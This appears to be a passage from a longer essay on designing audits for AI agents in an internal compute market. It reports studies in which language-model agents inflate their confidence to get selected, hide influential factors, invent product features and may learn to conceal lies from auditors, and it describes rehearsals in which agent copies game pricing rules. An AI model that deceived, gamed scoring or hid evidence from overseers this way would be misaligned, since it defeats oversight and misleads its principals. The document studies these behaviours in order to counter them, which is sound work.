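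Reviewing a single project reveals little about exaggeration if forecasts are uncertain. Suppose the errors in honest forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 credits, and the research agent adds 20 credits to every forecast. Even with honest forecasts, about 16% of projects would fall short by at least 20 credits. If headquarters reviews 16 independent projects together, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 5 credits, so an average shortfall of 20 would be very unlikely without exaggeration.

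Even when agents forecast honestly, the forecasts for the projects headquarters approves will be too high on average. If two agents honestly estimate the value of projects that are each worth 100 credits, one may by chance estimate 120 and the other 80. Headquarters funds the first project, which then returns 20 credits less than forecast. Headquarters should therefore compare an agent's shortfalls with those of other agents whose proposals faced similar competition, not with zero.

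The review must also happen while the agent still exists and can gain or lose from it. Matejka lists investigating budget differences afterward among the tools that may make managers more candid. Slack in the firms in that study still depended on the controller's autonomy, which suggests that whatever other tools the firms used had not eliminated the slack.

### Using measurements instead of requests

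For some resources, headquarters can avoid audits by no longer asking subunits how much they need. Google did this for many jobs on Borg, where users had often requested more than they needed. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that automatically sets each job's limits on memory and processor time.

Autopilot logs what each job actually uses. A program called a recommender then calculates a suitable limit, either from recent use or with machine learning. Users can also supply their own recommender. Autopilot passes the new limit to Borg, which enforces it on the machines. Autopilot can also change how many copies of a program run at once.

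Suppose a job has used at most 14 gigabytes of memory over the past week, and its owner would have requested 40 to be safe. A simple recommender that adds 10% to the week's peak would set the limit at 15.4 gigabytes. The owner's fear of running out no longer affects the limit, and nobody has to decide whether the request was dishonest.

At the time of the paper, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of the resources used across Google's computers. So the method can work at a very large scale, although this figure doesn't measure how much waste it prevented.

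Measurement works best for jobs that run continuously and change slowly. Headquarters can't tell from a log of last week's use that the research agent is about to start a much larger experiment, so it still has to rely on a forecast for that. Recorded use can also exceed real need, as it did when users ran busy loops.

### When checking makes people less honest

Many people are unwilling to lie every time they would gain by it, although the deterrence condition assumes that subunits are. An audit can also change how people feel about honesty. In *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006) propose that managers weigh the benefits of appearing honest against what they could gain by lying. An information system affects this choice because it gives the owner a better idea of how honest the manager is.

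According to *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit?* (2021), this experiment and a 2018 study both found that people reported more honestly when the superior knew more about how honest their budgets were. The article examines whether this benefit shrinks when the superior chooses to install an information system that provides this knowledge. Subordinates might see that choice as a sign of distrust, but they would be less likely to take offense at a system that everyone has to use.

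Hannan and colleagues studied whether the precision of the system also matters. Suppose a manager's true cost is 52 credits. A coarse system shows the owner only that the cost is between 40 and 60, so the manager can report 59 and still seem honest, but a report of 90 would be an obvious lie. A precise system would expose both lies. If the owner thinks equally badly of all liars, a manager who lies under the precise system has no reason to claim 59 rather than 90. More precise information could therefore reduce the number of lies but make the remaining ones larger. A penalty that grows with the size of the lie would again give managers a reason to keep their lies small.

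Weak audits can increase misreporting if they make managers feel distrusted. Suppose a false report would gain a manager 40 credits, but the manager would give up 45 credits to avoid lying. Without audits, the manager reports honestly. Headquarters then introduces audits with a detection probability of 0.08 and a penalty of 100 credits. A manager who is caught loses the 40-credit gain as well as the penalty, so the expected loss from lying is 0.08 × 140 = 11.2 credits. If feeling distrusted reduces the manager's dislike of lying to 20 credits, the total deterrent is only 31.2 credits, which is less than the 40-credit gain, so the manager starts to lie.

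It isn't clear that anything similar would happen with AI agents, and only tests on the agents can settle this. An agent has no pride for an audit to offend, but its training data may include many texts in which people treat an audited report as a game to win. A prompt that mentions audits could also lead it to think about lying when it otherwise wouldn't.

### What audits cost

The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the cost of cleaning up. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits from lower pollution at $7,300 per plant, but they stress that this depends on strong assumptions. Inside an AI organization, auditors' time may be scarcer than money. If each audit takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time, the company's four hours of review a week would cover 16 audits and leave no time to review code.

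Headquarters should compare this cost with the harm a false report does to the organization, which may be much smaller than the subunit's gain. In the earlier example of suppliers that raised their prices by 22%, about 166 credits moved between accounts each week, but the organization lost only 5. If those accounts don't affect important decisions, spending 100 credits a week on audits to stop the markup would be a waste. But if headquarters uses the accounts to decide which agents to expand or train further, the harm from later decisions could easily justify the expense.

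Auditors can also come to share the interests of the people they check. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on working for the same plant hadn't prevented this, because auditors still wanted to please future customers. But the same audit firms became more accurate when the experiment there changed how they were assigned and paid. This result is more hopeful than some researchers' argument that auditors can't stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client.

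Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where the work is complicated and an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. They also warn that the back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. Someone therefore has to check a few of the back-checks, though each layer can be much smaller than the one below it. With 1,000 reports, for example, headquarters could audit 200, repeat 40 of those audits, and have an engineer inspect 8 of the repeats.

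### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that they reduce misreporting. A low rank may mean only that nobody has run a good comparison.

| Design | Evidence | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy | Randomized experiment on 473 plants by Duflo and colleagues | Strong for the whole package | Concerns outside audits, and the parts may not work alone |
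| Letting the superior see how honest a report is | Experiments, including the one by Hannan and colleagues | Moderate | Subunits may take it as distrust |
| Controllers who answer to headquarters | Studies by Matejka, Indjejikian and Matejka, and Maas and Matějka | Moderate for easier targets, mixed for false data | Conflict between the controller's two roles |
| High-quality internal audit | Comparison of companies by Ege | Suggestive | Better-run companies may have both good auditors and honest managers |
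| Regular audits of a sample of claims | Several years of NHS coding audits | Weak for deterrence, good for measuring errors | No unaudited group for comparison |
| Measured use instead of requests | Google's experience with Autopilot | Practical at scale, but no direct test of honesty | Subunits can fake use, and past use may not predict future needs |
| Reviews after a project ends | The arithmetic of forecast errors | Untested here | The subunit may be gone before the review |

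## Designing audits for AI subunits

An auditor of AI agents can read complete logs and rerun an agent from a saved state, which no auditor can do with a division manager. But headquarters doesn't know in advance how a penalty will affect an agent, and an auditor built on the same model may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

Lessons from firms suggest a six-step procedure. Headquarters meters resource use where subunits can't interfere, records forecasts before anyone knows the results, and samples reports at random. It then has someone independent verify the sampled reports, attaches a consequence that changes what the agent does, and uses the findings to correct prices and training. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but four papers from 2026 cover parts of it.

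### Metering use and recording forecasts

The program that schedules accelerators can count hours, the gateway that passes requests to a language model can count tokens, and the test machines can count runs. The orchestrator should attach the project label to each entry, since an agent that labels its own spending can shift costs. Agents that write code may have access to the machines that hold the logs, so headquarters has to store the logs where agents can't edit them.

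Such logs are far more complete than any record a company has of how a manager spends the week, but they don't show whether a test run was necessary or how carefully an engineer reviewed the work.

A forecast should state the resources a job will need, the result the agent expects and how confident it is, and headquarters should save it with a timestamp before the work starts. Headquarters can also test for inflated forecasts in a way that is impossible with people. It can save an agent's state before the agent learns what the forecast is for, then ask two copies for the same forecast, telling only one that its answer will decide who gets the resources. If that copy is consistently more confident, the agent is inflating its forecasts, and headquarters can detect this before any results come in.

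*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* tested six agents, based on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that each found documents for a web query. A coordinator would use the two agents that reported the most confidence. Agents reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when only selection counted than when the experimenters simply repeated the question as a control. Of the agents that had been below the cutoff for selection, 95.8% now reported enough confidence to cross it. The neutral repeat itself changed answers by 0.185 on average, so headquarters needs many pairs of answers before it can accuse an agent of inflating its confidence.

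### Taking the gain out of being selected

Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agent believes its work has a 60% chance of being useful, but a rival has reported 70% and only one of them can be selected. The Brier score, a common accuracy score, subtracts the square of the error. Claiming 71% therefore lowers the agent's score by an average of 0.11² = 0.0121 points, while being selected may add a whole point. In the experiment, adding an accuracy reward cut the inflation from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents below the cutoff still crossed it.

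The paper's remedy, Audited Pivot Scoring, adjusts an agent's payment in four ways:

payment = − benefit of being selected − loss to the other agents + audited value of the agent's work, if selected + accuracy score

The first term cancels whatever the agent gains from being selected. The second is the charge from the VCG auction. In the example, an agent that beats its rival by exaggerating pays 0.70 points for displacing that rival and gets back an average of 0.60 for its own work. It therefore loses 0.10 points on average, plus 0.0121 for inaccuracy.

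Only the last two terms require an audit. If headquarters audits a fraction ε of reports, it divides those terms by ε when it audits, so with 10% auditing each audited result counts ten times. This keeps the average incentive the same at any audit rate above zero, but payments vary more when audits are rarer. With 10% auditing, no agent was audited in more than half of all rounds, and the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing, so the payments would be a poor training signal.

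The audits also have to include agents that weren't selected. Headquarters can occasionally run an experiment it rejected, if it is willing to use the accelerator hours, whereas a company can't find out how a factory it declined to build would have performed.

The paper proves that honest reporting is the only best choice under this payment, whatever the other agents report. The proof assumes that headquarters knows exactly what selection is worth, that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, and that they don't collude. Live models chose their own reports in two of the experiments, and a program calculated the best report in the others. In the second live experiment, models could look up the expected payoff of each possible report. With the accuracy reward alone, 75.3% of agents below the cutoff crossed it, compared with 0.8% under Audited Pivot Scoring.

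A simpler rule did nearly as well. It cancels the benefit of selection and rewards accuracy but charges nothing for displacing others. Under this rule, 2.1% crossed the cutoff, and the coordinator made the same selection as it would have with honest reports in 92.5% of cases, compared with 85.5% under the full method. But the full method was more robust in the calculated experiments. When headquarters misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, the full method still produced the honest selection in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% under the simpler rule.

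Neither figure is reassuring, because headquarters will rarely know the benefit of selection to within 5%. Where possible, it should keep selection from affecting the score at all, so that there is no benefit to cancel. Selection will still carry some benefit if headquarters later trains or copies the agents it selects most often.

### How often to audit each kind of report

Random sampling doesn't require the same audit rate for every report. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, calculate a separate probability for each possible claim. Let pay(k) be what claim k earns an agent, and pen(k) what the agent loses if an audit exposes the claim as false. An agent whose honest claim would earn u gains nothing by claiming k if the audit probability p(k) satisfies

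p(k) ≥ (pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

Suppose agents describe their jobs as small, medium or large and get accelerator hours worth 10, 20 or 40 credits. The penalty for a false claim is the value of the hours plus 20 credits, or 40 for a medium claim and 60 for a large one. To keep agents with small jobs honest, headquarters has to audit 10/40, or 25%, of medium claims and 30/60, or 50%, of large ones. It can ignore small claims, because nobody gains by making one falsely. If 60 of every 100 jobs are small, 30 medium and 10 large, these rates require 12.5 audits, while auditing 50% of all claims would require 50.

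In practice the rates should be slightly higher than 25% and 50%. At exactly those rates, an agent with a small job does equally well by lying or being honest, and Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for headquarters. Some versions of the problem therefore have no perfect solution, only rules that come arbitrarily close to one.

Some lies cost more to prevent than they take. If 95 of 100 jobs really are large, auditing half of the large claims takes more than 47 audits. At 10 credits per audit, that costs about 475 credits to stop five agents from overcharging by at most 30 credits each, or 150 in total, so the best rule would let those five lie.

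Headquarters could also adapt its rates to each week's mix of claims. Das and colleagues prove that this does no better than the best fixed rates if every audit costs the same, no single agent can noticeably change the mix, and penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. They also describe a way to learn good fixed rates over many rounds without knowing how common each kind of job is.

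Adapting does matter when the number of audits is limited. Suppose an engineer can do 15 audits for every 100 claims, which is enough as long as agents are honest. If every agent claims a large job, the chance of an audit is at most 15%, and a false claim earns 40 − 0.15 × 60 = 31 credits on average. That is more than an honest small or medium claim earns, so once all agents are lying, none of them gains by stopping. To prevent this, headquarters needs the capacity to audit more than a third of all claims (20/60), although it would normally use much less. The danger is greater with AI agents than with human managers, because copies of one model might all start exaggerating in the same week. But headquarters can also start a hundred auditing agents much faster than a company can hire auditors.

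The paper contains proofs and numerical examples but no experiments with language models. It also assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim. If audits catch only 80% of false claims, the rates in the example rise to about 31% and 62.5%.

### Why every report needs some chance of an audit

Agents may learn to leave out important information if reporting it makes an audit more likely. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that had to rate how much each part of a question influenced their answer. For some ratings, a verifier replaced the rated part of the question three times and counted how often the answer changed. It then deducted the squared difference between the rating and the result.

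Suppose a model rates how much each part of a question influenced its answer, and several parts each change the answer 90% of the time. An honest rating of 0.9 loses 0.03 points per audit on average, because the audit estimates influence from only three trials. A rating of zero would lose 0.84 points on average. But if the verifier audits parts in proportion to their ratings, it never checks a part rated zero, so the model scores best by claiming that no part influenced its answer.

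The remedy is to assign a small share of the audits regardless of the ratings. With a 10% share, a model that rates everything zero loses 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.084 points for each audit in the budget, while an honest model loses 0.03. But if each part changed the answer only half the time, the share would have to exceed 25%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that honest ratings are the only best choice when audits don't depend on the ratings. For a partial floor, they prove only that complete honesty beats rating everything zero. A program that searched for the most profitable ratings in 4,000 cases covered the ratings in between. Under proportional auditing, it rated 36.9% of the parts zero when they deserved higher ratings, while with a 10% floor, about 98% of its ratings were honest. Paying a bonus for each reported part that the verifier checked led the program to overrate parts that had no influence.

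Five live models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families chose ratings from a menu. When the menu showed the expected reward for each option, they almost always switched between hiding and honesty as the audit rule changed. When they saw only a description of the rule, they chose honesty much less often, even when it had the highest expected reward. In repeated games with feedback, their ratings moved in the predicted direction.

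Das and colleagues audit large claims most, while Zhang and colleagues warn against auditing what agents report as important. Their approaches differ because the agents have different incentives. An agent that claims more accelerator hours gets more, so large claims need the most auditing. A testing agent that reports a serious bug may gain nothing except closer scrutiny, so it has reason to stay silent. Headquarters should audit most where agents would gain most from lying, but also check some reports that nobody appears to have a reason to falsify, including reports that nothing went wrong.

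### Verifying with independent evidence

Headquarters can rerun a sample of tests from a saved state and compare the outcome and cost with the report. This is among the safest checks because it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so headquarters should repeat the run several times before treating a mismatch as a lie.

Where a check needs judgment, a second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two auditors each miss 20% of false reports and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. Two copies of one model may miss nearly the same 20%, so the second copy adds little. As in the Gujarat experiment, the audited subunit shouldn't choose or pay the auditor. Even then, an AI auditor can be biased if it finds the same bad arguments convincing as the subunit does.

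Headquarters can test an auditor by planting false reports. Some should contain errors that an engineer invented, and others should come from a copy of the audited agent that headquarters has told to cheat. If the auditor catches 90% of the first group but only 50% of the second, it needs a different model or better evidence. Headquarters can also use the share caught as the detection rate when calculating how large a penalty has to be. Planted reports do no harm in a copy of the system, whereas a company would find it awkward to put false invoices in its own books.

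### Consequences that an agent notices

An AI agent may not connect a lower score with anything it did, whereas a manager understands a smaller bonus without explanation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, which simulated a marketplace where language models wrote product listings and could win customers by inventing features. Even when instructed to be honest, the models invented 63–80% of the features they added under competitive pressure.

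The marketplace couldn't check the listings and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a seller's reputation by

c × (1 + λ × r) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c the overall severity. Complaint rates below the tolerance τ, set at about 7.5%, cost nothing. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation lost 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with none, to make up for customers' tendency to check trusted sellers less. A lower reputation meant fewer sales.

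Honest sellers kept all their sales under the tolerance, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. But if 60% of invented features and 5% of accurate ones led to complaints, the tolerance also let a calculating seller invent about 4.5% of its features without penalty. When the researchers told live models to exploit the tolerance, the models invented 47–77% of their features and lost their reputations.

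The penalty alone barely changed the models' behavior. It changed when, after each drop in reputation, they also got a short note with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. With a memory that preserved the lesson, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the memory, models went back to inventing features whenever their reputation recovered.

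Yang and colleagues conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest. A general reminder with the same timing had no effect, which supports this. But when the real note appeared in every round, models became more honest even if they lost nothing by lying, so the wording alone may explain some of the effect. The formula comes from assumptions about how customers complain, and the customers were simulated. The models that wrote the listings were real but are now old, and stronger ones may connect a penalty with its cause without help.

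Headquarters should tell an agent what an audit found and what it cost, and keep that record in the agent's memory. If an agent exists for only one task, the consequence has to pass to whoever created it, as with unpaid loans.

### When penalties teach concealment

Training is the most lasting consequence headquarters can impose, and the riskiest, because it could teach an agent to hide its lies rather than stop lying. None of the four papers tested this, but it could happen because hiding a lie also lowers the expected penalty, by reducing the chance of being caught.

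Suppose a false cost report gains an agent 40 credits, and headquarters takes back the gain and charges 200 credits when it detects the lie. If the agent's notes discuss the lie and headquarters detects it half the time, lying loses 80 credits on average. If the agent leaves the lie out of its notes and detection drops to 5%, lying gains 28 credits on average. Training on this penalty would discourage open lies but reward hidden ones, even if the agent never planned to hide them. An auditor who counted only the lies discussed in notes would wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked.

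Headquarters should still penalize some behavior, because instructions to be honest failed in Yang and colleagues' marketplace and lying remains profitable when it goes unpunished. The risk that an agent learns to conceal its behavior is greatest when the penalty depends on what it writes, because the agent can leave the incriminating text out. A penalty on verified actions is harder to escape, though the agent could still learn concealment if it can influence the evidence.

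Headquarters can reduce the risk by basing penalties on meter readings and reruns, and reading an agent's reasoning only to understand what happened. It should also keep some audits out of training. If an agent's false reports fall by half in the audits used for training but not in the others, the agent has learned to pass a particular kind of audit.

Before training agents on an audit finding, headquarters should check whether changing the rules would remove the problem. If audits show that a test run costs 18 credits but is priced at 20, headquarters can correct the price for the next period without punishing anyone. If several agents exploit the same loophole, closing it is safer than training each of them not to use it. Headquarters can change its rules faster than most companies can, but each change can open a new loophole and therefore requires another test.

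### A rehearsal with the testing agent

Before launching an internal market, headquarters can let copies of its agents try to profit from the rules. In the test-run example, each run costs the testing agent 20 credits, the price is also 20, and headquarters pays for the test environment. The coding agent buys 40 runs a week, so the organization gains 1,600 credits before fixed costs.

In a rehearsal, some copies of the subunit should get their normal instructions, and others should get an explicit order to raise their score in any way the rules allow. If every copy got normal instructions, the rehearsal would miss loopholes that a better model, or the same model after months of training, might find. The copies told to raise their score should also get a table of what each action earns, because the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments often missed a profitable strategy until they saw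 the payoffs.

Suppose one copy of the testing agent discovers that it can split each run into two halves, each costing it 10 credits but selling for 20. A full test now costs the coding agent 40 credits, so the coding agent buys only 30 tests.

| Weekly result | Honest copies | Copies that split runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs billed | 40 | 60 |
| Metered cost per billed run | 20 | 10 |
| Testing agent's surplus | 0 | 600 |
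| Coding agent's surplus | 1,600 | 900 |
| Organization's gain before fixed cost | 1,600 | 1,500 |

Every invoice is accurate, and the two surpluses still add up to the organization's gain. The warning sign is that one agent's surplus rises while the final result gets worse. Headquarters should measure that result independently, for example by counting errors in the finished speech-recognition software, because the coding agent could also overstate what tests are worth.

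Comparing what a subunit requests with what it uses can reveal other tricks. If the coding agent orders 50 runs but opens the results of only 35, it may be hoarding or protecting next week's budget. Two other warning signs are a sudden rise in the most profitable kind of claim, which could overwhelm the auditors, and a fall in the share of planted false reports that the auditors catch.

Headquarters should decide before launch how much gaming it will tolerate, because agents and engineers will have adapted to the market by the time problems appear. The natural limit is the point where a quota would do better. Suppose each run is worth 20 credits more than usual to the coding agent in half of all weeks and 20 less in the other half. At a price of 20, the agent would buy 50 runs in good weeks and 30 in bad ones. A fixed quota of 40 would be ten runs too low in the good weeks and ten too high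 in the bad ones, which would cost the organization 100 credits a week compared with the market. Headquarters should therefore switch to the quota when weekly losses from gaming and the cost of audits together exceed 100 credits.

Splitting runs would use up all 100 credits, even before anyone paid for an audit. If headquarters can't prevent splitting, for example by billing for metered machine time, it should start with the quota and base it on the need measured in the rehearsal, not on last week's use.
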